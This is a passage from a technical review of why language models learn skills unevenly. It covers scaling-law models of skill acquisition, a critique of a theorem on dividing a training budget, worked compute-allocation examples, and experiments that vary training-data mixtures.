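Here η is an effective learning rate, the sum runs over all skills, and N₀ represents effort that benefits no skill, for instance because of gradient noise. If N₀ is zero, the total rate of progress is always η, so training has an exactly fixed budget that is divided among the skills.

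If two skills have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and there is no waste, the common skill gets 90% of the progress at the start. By the time the network has learned 99% of the common skill, it has learned about 40% of the rare one. The network is then learning the rare skill faster than it did at the start, with about 87% of the progress going to that skill, because little of the common skill is left to learn.

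The Domino model is the extreme case, in which there is no waste and each skill is far more frequent than the next. The network learns one skill at a time, each in the same time t₀, so it finishes the nth skill after n × t₀.

The choice of optimiser can also change how well a model learns each skill from the same data. In simulations with the Geometry model, Ziming Liu and colleagues compared Adam with two newer optimisers, AdEMAMix and Lion. AdEMAMix did better than Adam on the skills Adam had learned best and worse on those Adam had learned worst. With Lion, many skills were learned either very well or very poorly, and which ones succeeded was partly random. These results come from a simplified model with a few dozen skills, but they suggest that part of a model's unevenness could depend on the optimiser, which developers choose for its speed.

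They also tried to counteract the advantage of frequent skills in a real language model, GPT-2 small. They gave each token a weight equal to its loss, because rare skills tend to have higher losses. Doing this for the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps sped up training, but continuing for longer reduced the gain or even slowed training. They think this is because some high-loss tokens are simply unpredictable, and giving them extra weight adds noise.

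### Where the models disagree

The quantization and Domino models agree on the order of learning and on the exponent for parameters. They disagree about how long rare skills have to wait. For α = 0.4, their predictions are:

| | Quantization model | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn the nth skill | proportional to n^1.4 | proportional to n |
| Time for the 100th skill, relative to the first | 631 | 100 |
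| Growth in number of skills from ten times the steps | 5.2 times | 10 times |
| Exponent for training steps | 0.29 | 0.40 |

In the quantization model, rare skills are learned slowly because their own gradients are weak. In the Domino model, they are delayed while the optimiser learns other skills, but then take no longer to learn than common ones. For someone trying to fix a weakness, raising the skill's frequency speeds up learning directly if the quantization model is right, but if the Domino model is right, a modest increase may have no effect until the skill becomes more frequent than one learned before it.

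Michaud and colleagues trained their parity networks with Adam, which may explain why the networks learned rare subtasks sooner than the group's theory predicted. Ziming Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several Adam settings and found that the exponents depended on them. With the best settings, the exponents tended to fall between the two models' predictions.

Results from large language models are just as hard to interpret. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which examined how to balance model size against data, fitted exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given the parameter exponent, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25 and the Domino model predicts 0.34. A later reanalysis of the same results put the data exponent at 0.37, closer to the Domino model. Because the estimate depends on how researchers fit the same set of training runs,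 these results can't settle which mechanism is at work.

The Domino model's assumption that each skill is far more common than the next also looks unrealistic. With frequencies proportional to k^(−1.4), the first skill is only 2.6 times as common as the second, and the 100th is barely more common than the 101st. The Geometry model does not need this assumption. For frequencies proportional to 1/k (Zipf's law), it gave a parameter exponent of about 0.34, the same as Chinchilla's, while the other two models predict zero. The agreement is striking, but it rests on a single number from a simulation of 1,000 abstract skills.

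### Limits on size and data together

A network can lack a skill because it is too small or because it has seen too few examples. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which studies how a network's design affects its scaling, combines both limits in a formal version of the quantization model. Skill k becomes learnable when the number of training tokens D reaches Tₖ/pₖ, where Tₖ is the number of relevant tokens the skill requires and pₖ is the share of training tokens that are relevant to it. The network then allocates its parameters to the learnable skills, from most to least frequent, until the parameters run out. Because Tₖ can differ between skills, a common skill that needs many examples may become learnable after a rarer one that needs few.

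In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how limits on model size and data interact. They trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million tokens, going over the text repeatedly. The Chinchilla formula adds a term for parameters to a term for data, so it predicts that a shortage of data raises loss by the same amount for models of every size. In the experiments, the shortage raised loss more for larger models. One would expect this if small models lack the capacity for the rarer skills even with ample data, while larger models have the capacity but see too few examples.

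Xu and colleagues proposed a formula called SoftQ, in which the loss depends mainly on whichever is scarcer, model size or data. It fitted their results and an independent set better than the Chinchilla formula, and it also did better than a more recent scaling law that Michaud derived from quanta. This supports the idea that size and data jointly limit learning. It gives little support to the idea of discrete skills, because a formula for the average loss can fit equally well whether learning is abrupt or gradual.

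### Skills that depend on other skills

Frequency can't fully explain the order of learning if some skills build on others. Ziming Liu and colleagues gave a network three equally frequent parity tasks, two on separate pairs of digits and a third on all four digits. The network began to learn the third task just after it mastered the first two. When they replaced the third task with one on four unrelated digits, the network learned the replacement much later. In simulations with the Resource model, a chain of such dependencies could make the network learn the rarest skill first and the most common one last.

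Real language models also seem to learn components before combinations. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Emmy Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed nine open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through up to a trillion tokens of pretraining. It tested them on 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combinations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models usually learned a combination after its parts. They learned to copy text first, then to perform many simple operations on words and extract facts from a passage. They learned logic and simple world knowledge later, and multi-step arithmetic later still.

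The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The developers had trained the models on different data, including one mixture weighted towards code and another towards ordinary language. If frequency alone set the order, one would expect these differences to change it, unless the skills are about equally common in all large collections of text. The similarity appears when a task counts as learned at a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, but not when the threshold is a fraction of each model's own best score. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place in its ranking, which raises the correlation if the models fail at the same ones.

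In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) propose that the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p. The frequency p is the share of examples that require the skill, and κ measures how hard the skill is to learn given what the network can already do. For example, learning to compute the eighth power of a number is hard from scratch but easy for a network that can already square numbers and apply that operation three times.

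They tested the theory on parity tasks. Among 64 independent tasks of equal complexity, the networks tended to learn the more frequent ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. A second test used tasks in which the answer to a "child" task combines the answer to its "parent" task with another parity. When child tasks appeared only 1.1 times as often as parent tasks, the networks learned the parents first. When child tasks appeared five times as often, the networks learned most of the children first, apparently by finding a direct route that did not use the parent.

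Minniti and colleagues have not tested the theory on natural language or large models. The closest they came was training a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to turn numerals into English words using 300 examples. The components it learned later tended to be rarer in the data. It did worst on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, for which the examples provided little evidence. They then gave a larger Transformer an additional training target, taken from a model whose structure followed a hand-written program for naming numbers. Accuracy on numbers with such zeros rose from 61.7% to 89.0%. The skill's rarity in the data had limited what ordinary training achieved, but the added target overcame much of that limit.

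## Theory: dividing a fixed training budget among tasks

In a May 2026 preprint, Shu and Wei explain jaggedness by treating training as a process that spreads a finite budget of parameter change unevenly over capabilities. They don't assume that knowledge comes in separate skills. Their theory starts from gradients, whereas the quantization model and its successors start from how often the data requires a skill. Shu and Wei's theory should therefore also cover unevenness that comes from rewards, network design or interactions between tasks.

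Their main theorem is wrong as stated, and the part that is true is close to a definition. A much simpler model, in which a developer divides compute between two tasks, gives a better idea of why capabilities would stay uneven.

### Gains and energy shares

Shu and Wei write fᵢ(θ) for a model's level at capability i when its parameters are θ. The gain is the level after training minus the level before. They define jaggedness as the variance of the gains, which is their average squared distance from their mean. This definition measures improvement rather than final skill, and it doesn't compare the model with people. For example, a model that rises from 20 to 60 on one test and stays at 60 on another counts as jagged, even though its final scores are equal.

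A training step changes the parameters by some amount Δθ. To a first approximation it changes capability i by ∇fᵢ · Δθ, which means multiplying the change in each parameter by the slope of fᵢ for that parameter and adding up the results. The energy share is one capability's part of the total:

Eᵢ = |∇fᵢ · Δθ| / Σⱼ |∇fⱼ · Δθ|

A step that raises one capability by 0.3 and another by 0.1 has energy shares of 75% and 25%.

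Shu and Wei derive two theorems from these definitions. According to the concentration theorem, if most of the energy keeps going to a few capabilities, jaggedness stays above a certain level. According to the trade-off theorem, prioritizing one capability on a finite budget can limit the others, unless the capabilities are coupled so that improving one also improves another.

### The linear example

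Shu and Wei illustrate the mechanism with a model of two capabilities that are linear in the parameters, f₁ = u · θ and f₂ = v · θ, where u and v are unit vectors. The training loss is ½‖Aθ − b‖², and the matrix A determines how sensitive the loss is to each direction. If u is close to the most sensitive direction and v is nearly at right angles to it, gradient descent moves the parameters much further along u than along v. The first capability then improves quickly and the second slowly, even though the second is not intrinsically difficult.

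Some invented numbers show how this plays out. Suppose that u and v are at right angles, both capabilities start at 0, the best level of each is 1, and the loss is

½ × [9 × (1 − f₁)² + (1 − f₂)²]

The gradient is nine times as long in the first direction as in the second, so the energy shares start at 90% and 10%. With a learning rate of 0.01, training goes as follows:

| Steps | Capability 1 | Capability 2 | Current energy share of capability 1 | Jaggedness |
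|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 52% | 0.117 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.2% | 0.033 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.99 | almost 0% | almost 0 |

The unevenness is large early in training and then disappears, because the first capability runs out of room to improve and the second catches up. Shu and Wei expect lasting jaggedness when energy is concentrated over a substantial early part of training, but in their example the early part does not decide the outcome. The gap lasts only if training stops before the slower capability has caught up, or if the first one has much more room to improve. Both conditions are plausible for language models, whose developers stop training long before the models learn the rarest skills, but they are additional assumptions.

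Shu and Wei then add an auxiliary objective, an extra term in the loss that rewards the second capability directly. In the numerical version, adding 8 × ½ × (1 − f₂)² makes both capabilities improve at the same speed. The neglected capability recovers, as the theory predicts, but the first does not slow down, so this example contains no trade-off.

### Why the concentration theorem fails

As long as capabilities are improving, the energy share equals the share of the first-order gain, so uneven energy goes with uneven gains, as expected. The theorem is informative only if it can connect the shares at each step to the total gains over a whole run.

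Shu and Wei weight each capability's energy share by the size of the step and add up the results over training. They use this cumulative energy to derive a lower bound on each capability's gain, and conclude that the gains must vary at least as much as the bounds do. This does not follow, because two gains with lower bounds of 1 and 0.5 could both be exactly 1.

A small example with two linear capabilities shows the failure. Their gradients are at right angles, the first with length 1 and the second with length 2. Training moves the parameters by 1 along the first gradient and then by 0.5 along the second. Each step puts all its energy into one capability, so the cumulative energies are 1 and 0.5. The gains are 1 × 1 = 1 and 2 × 0.5 = 1. The gains are equal, so jaggedness is zero, but by the theorem it should be at least 0.0625, the variance of 1 and 0.5.

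The example also shows that jaggedness depends on the units used to measure each capability. Doubling the size of the second capability's units would make its gradient length 1, its gain 0.5, and jaggedness exactly 0.0625, without changing the model. As with the index that Morris and colleagues proposed, the capabilities must be on a common scale before anyone can say whether gains are even, and the theory does not provide one.

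The claim does hold if the ratio of gain to energy is the same constant k for every capability throughout training. Each gain is then k times the cumulative energy, and jaggedness is k² times the variance of the energies. A weaker version holds when the ratio varies between a minimum m and a maximum M. If the two capabilities have cumulative energies w₁ and w₂, the first must out-gain the second by at least

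m × w₁ − M × w₂

In the counterexample this is 1 × 1 − 2 × 0.5, or zero, so it does not guarantee uneven gains. If one capability received ten times the energy of another and the ratio varied at most threefold, the first would have to gain at least 3.3 times as much. Extreme concentration therefore produces uneven gains, but a moderate imbalance may not.

Another weakness is that energy is defined using absolute values. A step that raises one capability by 0.2 and lowers another by 0.2 has equal energy shares, even though it pushes the two apart. Equal shares can therefore indicate equal progress only if the gains are positive.

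### Large gradients without large gains

*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether the ratio is constant in practice. The researchers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train three language models, with about 3 or 7 billion parameters each, on mixtures of tasks. They sampled every task equally often and estimated the squared length of each task's gradient, which should determine the task's progress under a plain gradient step.

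In a mixture of three mathematics datasets, the squared gradient for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times as large as for the harder problems, but arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on a mixture of four different tasks, programming had the largest gradients throughout and some of the smallest gains.

Wu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences between the tasks' losses. For a well-behaved loss, the ratio of the squared gradient to the improvement still available lies between two constants, but these constants differ from task to task. The simplest case is a loss of ½ax², where x is the distance from the optimum and a measures how steeply the loss curves. The gradient is ax, so the squared gradient is a²x², which is 2a times the remaining loss. If one task has a = 33 and another has a = 1, the first has 33 times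 the squared gradient when both have the same amount left to learn. Within a single task, though, the gradient does shrink as the remaining loss shrinks.

They also sampled tasks with large gradients more often, while giving every task at least a 10% chance of being sampled. The average score fell in five of six comparisons, in one case from 69.7% to 66.0%, which suggests that tasks with larger gradients do not necessarily offer larger gains.

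This tests Shu and Wei's theory only indirectly. Wu and colleagues measured gradients in only one block of each network, did not compute energy shares, and measured gains in reward over dozens of steps, a span over which first-order approximations can break down. Still, a 33-fold difference in squared gradient brought no corresponding advantage in learning, so a constant ratio of gain to energy is hard to believe. A developer could not predict a model's future strengths from which tasks produce the largest gradients.

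### Trade-offs and coupling

Energy shares always add up to 100%, so one can rise only if another falls. But a capability can keep improving at the same rate while its share falls. Suppose two tasks have gradients at right angles, and a model improves equally fast on both under plain gradient descent. If the developer doubles the first task's weight in the loss, the model improves twice as fast on the first task and exactly as fast as before on the second. The second task's energy share still drops from a half to a third.

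A real trade-off requires something that is used up. The optimiser can create one by fixing the size of each step. Sign gradient descent does this, which is why Ziming Liu and colleagues found that skills with independent directions still competed for progress under it, as they also do in the group's Resource model. If a step has length 1 and the two capabilities have gradients of length 1 at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem limits the possible gains a and b to

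a² + b² ≤ 1

The step can give a gain of 1 to one capability or about 0.71 to each of two. This kind of competition is fairly mild, since dividing the step evenly produces more total gain than concentrating it on one capability.

These figures change with coupling, which depends on the angle between the two gradients. If both gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle is 0.5, a step of length 1 along the first gradient raises the first capability by 1 and the second by 0.5. Jaggedness is then 0.0625, compared with 0.25 for gradients at right angles. If the cosine is −0.5, the same step lowers the second capability by 0.5, and jaggedness is 0.56.

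Theoretical work on harmful coupling between unequal tasks began well before 2026. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a theorem about networks that learn several features of the data at once. If the features differ in strength and their learning is coupled, the strong ones can starve the weak ones of gradient. *Ray Interference* (2019) studies reinforcement learning in which every part of the objective interferes with every other. The learner then tends to master one part at a time, with long plateaus in between. The earlier stages all suppress the last part, so the learner may be worse at that part when it finally starts to learn it than at the start of training. Both theories explain why a weak skill can stay weak without using the concept of energy.

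### Five untested predictions

Shu and Wei make five predictions for experiments on real training runs:

1. Early concentration of energy will forecast later jaggedness.
2. Scaling up a model under a narrow objective will not necessarily remove the imbalance, and may leave a floor under jaggedness even after allowing for overall progress.
3. Auxiliary objectives for neglected capabilities, such as planning or consistency, will raise their energy share and speed up their development.
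4. Penalising the concentration of energy will make gains more even, at some cost to the strongest capabilities.
5. Positive coupling will make it cheaper to even out capabilities, and negative coupling will make it more expensive.

Shu and Wei test none of these predictions in the preprint. Most researchers would expect the third anyway, since training directly on a skill usually improves it. The first is the most distinctive. A fair test of it would have to check whether early energy predicts more than early gains do, because the two are nearly the same under the theory's assumptions. Shu and Wei acknowledge that a model's abilities can be divided into capabilities in more than one way, and that the measured energy depends on the division. They also accept that first-order gains may miss skills that develop late or build on others.

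*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) cites the theory and studies a related problem in small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. In its task, each board contains four records that place weights in five slots. The network has to predict the category of the next board, which depends only on the total weight in slot 1 and on what happened on earlier boards. The networks learned to add up the weights in slot 1, which the training objective rewarded, but learned little about the totals in the other slots. After training, a simple classifier that read the network's internal state could recover the slot 1 total 97% to 98% of the time, but the other totals only 5% to 10%.

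Tsiokos also took a network that already computed all five totals exactly and trained it further on the prediction task. A single update introduced errors into the totals, and blocking the gradient from the prediction task prevented this. Negative coupling would produce such a result, but he says the experiment does not identify interference as the mechanism.

Other results in the same study are hard to attribute to allocation. Networks that received the exact totals as input still made some errors, and the number of errors depended on the format of the totals. The networks misread between 0 and 2 boards when each possible total had its own on/off input, and between 10 and 317 when the totals were given as plain numbers. The information and the number of training steps were the same for both formats.

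### A developer's budget

The scarce resource in a real training run is compute, since every operation spent on one task is unavailable for another. As an illustration, suppose a developer has 101 units of compute to divide between two unrelated tasks. Their losses, measured above the floor, are

L₁ = C₁^(−0.5)

L₂ = 10 × C₂^(−0.5)

C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of compute the tasks receive. The same compute leaves ten times as much loss on the second task, so it is the harder one in this sense. Three ways of dividing the budget give these results:

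| Division of the budget | C₁ | C₂ | L₁ | L₂ | Gap (L₂ / L₁) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute | 50.5 | 50.5 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 10 | 1.55 |
| Lowest total loss | 17.9 | 83.1 | 0.24 | 1.10 | 4.6 | 1.33 |
| Equal losses | 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 |

Under the equal split, one more unit of compute lowers the loss on the hard task ten times as much as on the easy one, so the developer can reduce the total loss by moving compute to the hard task. The benefit of each extra unit shrinks as the hard task receives more. When the easy task has 17.9 units and the hard task has 83.1, an extra unit lowers the loss equally on either task, and moving any more compute raises the total loss. The hard task's loss is then still 4.6 times the easy task's.

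To make the losses equal, the developer would have to take almost all the compute away from the easy task. Compared with the efficient split, the loss on the easy task would rise from 0.24 to 1.00, while the loss on the hard task would fall only from 1.10 to 1.00. An even division of compute can thus produce very uneven skill, and a developer who divides compute efficiently will choose to remove only some of that unevenness.

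When losses fall more slowly with compute, the efficient split leaves a larger gap between the tasks, and equalizing their losses requires a more uneven split. If the hard task has r times the loss of the easy one at equal compute, and both tasks have exponent b, the efficient split leaves a loss ratio of r^(1/(1+b)). Equal losses require giving the hard task r^(1/b) times as much compute as the easy one. With r = 10 and an exponent of 0.1, closer to those that Michaud and colleagues measured in Pythia, the efficient split leaves the hard task with 8.1 times the loss, while equal losses would require giving it ten billion times as much compute.

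The tenfold difference is an assumption, and it may partly reflect the units of loss rather than how hard people find the tasks. Equal losses also do not mean equal skill relative to people. The model shows how a fixed budget can sustain a gap, but it does not estimate the gap in any real system.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, solved a very similar problem for datasets that contain several groups, such as photographs of older and younger patients. They assumed that the loss on each group follows a power law in the number of examples from that group. If p is the exponent, σ² the size of the reducible loss and γ the group's share of the population, the division of data that minimises average loss gives each group an amount proportional to

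(γ × σ²)^(1/(p+1))

When the γ values are equal, the σ² values are 1 and 10, and p = 0.5, the ratio is 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, as in the two-task model.

Their formula also covers tasks of unequal importance. If users need the easy task ten times as often as the hard one, the difference in use cancels out the difference in difficulty, so the equal split becomes efficient and the tenfold gap is the best outcome for the average user. If the tasks are equally hard but one accounts for only 10% of use, the formula assigns it about 19% of the data when p = 0.5. That is more than its share of use, but its loss is still about twice that of the common task.

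Rolf and colleagues tested their model on five datasets by training on different proportions of two groups. The losses of individual groups often changed a lot while the average over the population hardly changed. This suggests that a developer can sometimes reduce unevenness without raising the average loss much. The two-task model has the same property near its optimum. With 10 units on the easy task and 91 on the hard one, the gap falls from 4.6 to 3.3 and the total loss rises by only 2%.

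They tested this by predicting readers' ratings from book reviews, with history and fantasy books as the two groups. They fitted scaling laws to 2,500 reviews from each group and used them to choose the split with the lowest predicted loss on the worse-off group. This split did better for the worse-off group than equal or population-based proportions, without raising the average loss. However, results varied between trials, and the fitted exponents often differed between groups, although the formula assumes they are the same.

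Work on larger networks gives some support to the assumption of a common exponent. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) reports that a language pair's weight in the training mixture changes its loss but not the rate at which the loss falls as the model grows. The model behaves as if it split its capacity between the language pairs. *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that subtasks in toy problems kept constant shares of a network's neurons as the network grew.

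### What transfer changes

So far the two tasks have been unrelated, but compute spent on one task often helps another. Rolf and colleagues represent this by adding to each group's loss a term that shrinks as the total data from all groups grows. The term is the same however the developer divides a given total, so the best division does not change.

Transfer can also make a unit of compute on one task count as a fraction of a unit on the other. If the fraction is 10% in both directions, the lowest total loss in the two-task model falls from 1.33 to 1.27, but the gap at that point is still 4.6. If each task instead cancels out 10% of the compute spent on the other, the lowest total loss rises to 1.41, again with a gap of 4.6. In both cases, transfer changes the model's overall performance without making it more even.

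If transfer is so strong that half of the compute spent on each task counts towards the other, the efficient choice is to spend the entire budget on the hard task. The easy task still reaches a loss of 0.14 through transfer, while the hard task reaches 1.00. Both losses are lower than at the efficient split without transfer, but the hard task's loss is now 7.1 times the easy task's.

Transfer that helps only the weaker task can widen the gap if the developer adjusts the budget in response. Suppose half of the compute spent on the easy task also counts towards the hard one, with no transfer in the other direction. If the budget stays split into 17.9 and 83.1 units, the gap falls from 4.6 to 4.4. But compute spent on the easy task now improves both tasks, so an efficient developer moves more of the budget there, and the gap grows to 5.8. This move lowers the total loss, so a developer who cares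 about the average will accept the wider gap.

How much transfer to expect depends on what the tasks have in common and on how much the model can store. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) expresses this as a limit on a shared representation, the part of a network that several tasks use. The total information it can provide about the answers to all tasks is at most its capacity plus the redundancy among the answers:

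total useful information ≤ capacity + redundancy

Suppose the representation can hold one bit and there are two yes/no questions, each with both answers equally likely. If the answers are unrelated, the redundancy is zero and the limit is one bit, so the network can answer one question perfectly or have partial information about both. If the answers are always identical, the redundancy is one bit and the limit rises to two, since the same stored bit answers both questions. Closely related tasks can therefore share capacity that unrelated tasks would have to divide.

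This limit depends on the size of the representation, not the compute spent on training it, so a larger model can relax the limit. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for simple networks, where tasks can damage one another if the shared part of the network is too small but do not interfere if it is large enough. The outcome also depends on how similar the tasks are and how much weight each one has in training.

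*ATLAS* (2025), a scaling law for models trained on several languages, separates the effects of model capacity and data. One exponent describes how the model size needed changes with the number of languages, and another describes how the data needed changes. As languages are added, each needs less text of its own if the data exponent is negative, which is positive transfer, and more if it is positive. Adding languages can reduce the data each one needs while increasing the model size needed, so adding parameters could make a harmful mixture helpful without changing its proportions.

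## Experiments that change the mixture of training data

The theories so far imply that a model gets better at a skill when developers devote a larger share of the training data to that skill, and that other skills may suffer. Researchers can test this by training the same kind of model several times on the same number of tokens, changing only the proportions of the data. Apart from chance variation between runs, any difference in the results comes from the mixture. This is much stronger evidence about causes than comparing released models, which also differ in size, design and training methods.

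### Predicting loss from the mixture

Training a large model on every possible mixture would take too much compute, so most of this work tries to predict the best mixture from small runs. DoReMi, a 2023 method by Xie and colleagues, used a small model to choose the proportions for a larger one. It gave more weight to the kinds of text on which the small model lagged furthest behind a reference model.

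Ye and colleagues then proposed a formula, which *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, counts among the earliest attempts at explicit prediction. It gives the loss on domain i, where a domain is a kind of text such as code or Wikipedia:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(Σ tᵢⱼ hⱼ)

Here hⱼ is domain j's share of the training data, and tᵢⱼ measures its effect on the loss on domain i. The more negative tᵢⱼ is, the more domain j helps. Suppose t is −3 for the effect of code on its own loss and 0 for the effect of all other text. Raising code from 10% to 20% of the mixture then multiplies the part of the code loss above cᵢ by exp(−0.3), or about 0.74. Going from 20% to 30% multiplies what is left by 0.74 again, so each additional 10 percentage points of code reduces the loss by less than the previous 10.

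The shares must add up to one, so a change in kᵢ can cancel the effect of adding the same number to every t in the formula. The formula can therefore measure only how much a domain helps compared with the text it displaces. For example, a fitted t alone cannot establish whether training on code helps or harms a model's English.

Ye and colleagues' formula applies to one model size and one length of training, and the survey says that handling these separately from the mixture introduces appreciable error. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put everything into one formula:

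L = E + 1 / (Σ Cᵢ hᵢ^γᵢ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The researchers fitted this additive law to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on seven kinds of text, and used it to predict the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The average error was 0.3% on one collection of web pages and 4.5% on Wikipedia. A more flexible joint law, in which A and B also depend on the mixture, cut the error on Wikipedia to 2.1% but raised the error on code from 1.2% to 2.5%.

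The second term of the additive law contains neither N nor D, so if one mixture leaves a model 0.1 worse on some domain than another mixture would, a larger model trained for longer has the same disadvantage. The joint law keeps this term and adds effects of the mixture that shrink with scale. If either law held at every scale, training with more compute on the same mixture would never completely remove the mixture's effects. But the largest model in the test had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 150 billion tokens, so the test is little evidence that either law holds at every scale.

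Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, derive such a law from the quantization model. They assume that all domains share the most common skills but that each has its own rare ones. These rare skills compete for a limited capacity N, and the model learns those that lower its training loss most. The loss on a domain is then approximately

Lᵢ = cᵢ × xᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ × (D × hᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ

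where xᵢ is the number of the domain's skills that the model has room for. The second term is noise from having seen too few examples, and it shrinks as the domain's own data grows.

If two domains differ only in their share of the data and b = 0.4, the one with 90% gets about 9^(1/1.4), or 4.8, times as many skills as the one with 10%. The first term of its loss is lower by a factor of only about 1.9, so the losses are less uneven than the mixture. If capacity were the only limit, the best training mixture for a given use would match the proportions of domains in that use. The noise term shifts the best mixture towards domains that are harder to learn, as in Rolf and colleagues' formula for groups.

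Dai and Zheng compared their law with earlier ones on 64 models with a billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 domains. Their law predicted the losses for unseen mixtures with an average error of 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for a version of the additive law and 7.0% for Ye and colleagues' formula. It needed only 85 fitted constants, while the additive law needed 595. The absolute errors were closer, at 0.034 for Dai and Zheng's law and 0.059 for Ye and colleagues' formula, so that formula's large percentage errors must come mostly from domains where the loss is low. The fit supports the idea that domains compete for capacity, although a formula can fit well without describing the mechanism.

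A single short training run can also mislead developers about the best mixture, leading them to use far too much of one kind of text. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed web text with about 117 million tokens of high-quality Wikipedia articles. A run 16 times as long with the same proportions repeats those articles 16 times as often, and the benefit of repetition runs out. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share of web text in a short run was 85 percentage points away from the best share in the full run. Shrinking the set of articles along with the run, so that the number of repetitions matched, reduced the error to 10 points. However, this correction made predictions worse for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, and several longer uncorrected runs could do as well as one corrected run.

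### From loss to skill

A lower loss on Wikipedia does not guarantee more correct answers. Shukor and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of the same seven domains and gave them standard tests. One mixture minimised the predicted average loss, and another minimised the predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small dataset used to train assistants.

| Test (% correct) | Lowest average loss | Lowest OpenHermes loss | Equal shares | Collection's original shares |
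|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32 | 37 | 30 | 25 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 60 | 67 | 46 | 51 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 72 | 72 | 70 | 71 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Changing the mixture shifted scores by 12 points on MMLU and 21 on BoolQ but hardly affected the other three benchmarks. Some skills evidently depend much more than others on the mixture of training data. The MMLU and BoolQ results need some caution, because the weakest models did no better than guessing and only one model was trained on each mixture.

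Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, kept 70% of the data fixed as ordinary Python code and varied the remaining 30%, which could contain programming exercises with instructions, 12 newly designed synthetic tasks such as planning and search, or 15 synthetic tasks from earlier research, such as copying a sequence. The loss changed detectably with the task's own share of the data on 14 of the 27 synthetic tasks, or on 8 after a correction for the number of tests. The loss on copying and reversing sequences hardly changed. With nine runs per task and typically a fourfold range of shares, a weak effect could easily have gone undetected, but the results don't support the idea that every skill improves as its share of the data increases.

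Rubin then gave all the models the same further training and scored each by the percentage of 164 programming problems it solved at least once in 20 attempts. The model whose variable portion was entirely new synthetic tasks scored 15.9%, slightly below the 16.5% of a model trained only on Python. The score was 19.5% with exercises alone and 22.6% with three quarters exercises and one quarter synthetic tasks. The last two scores differ by only five problems, so the best proportion is uncertain. Still, the data on which the models improved most reliably did not help most with programming.

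An automatic scheduler made this mismatch worse. It shifted training towards the tasks whose loss was predicted to fall most soon, and within 5,000 of 60,000 steps it had cut the exercises to less than 5% of the variable portion. Models trained this way scored 2.4 to 11.0 points lower than comparable models with fixed mixtures. Allocating compute to the tasks whose loss falls fastest can therefore leave a skill that users want undertrained.

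Larger experiments also show trade-offs. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. With the number of tokens fixed, a larger share of code reduced performance on tasks that require a lot of knowledge and especially on mathematical reasoning, while a larger share of mathematical text reduced performance on tasks that require reasoning across several fields. The result for code suggests that training on one technical subject does not always improve performance on another.

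A small amount of well-chosen data can repair a weakness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, was weakest at mathematics and code after pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens. Its developers then continued training four copies on 10 billion tokens each, less than 1% of the original amount, with a different mixture for each copy. Every copy improved substantially except the one whose mixture was all code. Only the copy trained on a balanced mixture with added code improved on every benchmark.

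Sometimes the first few percent of a type of training data provide most of its benefit. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) reports results for a model with 150 million parameters trained on mixtures of general mathematical web pages and worked solutions. The loss was 1.613 when worked solutions made up 10% of the data and reached its minimum of 1.608 at 20%. Introducing the solutions later in training brought no benefit.

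### Thresholds in learning facts

Skill can also respond to data in sudden jumps, as Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They created biographies of fictional people, each with five facts such as birth city and employer, and mixed them into educational web text. They counted a fact as learned if the model completed a sentence about it exactly.

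Gu and colleagues found that models with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training tokens. Accuracy began to climb steadily only when the share exceeded 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy at shares up to 30% but reached 80% accuracy at a share of 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps. When the researchers fixed the share and varied model size instead, accuracy again stayed near zero up to some size and then rose quickly.

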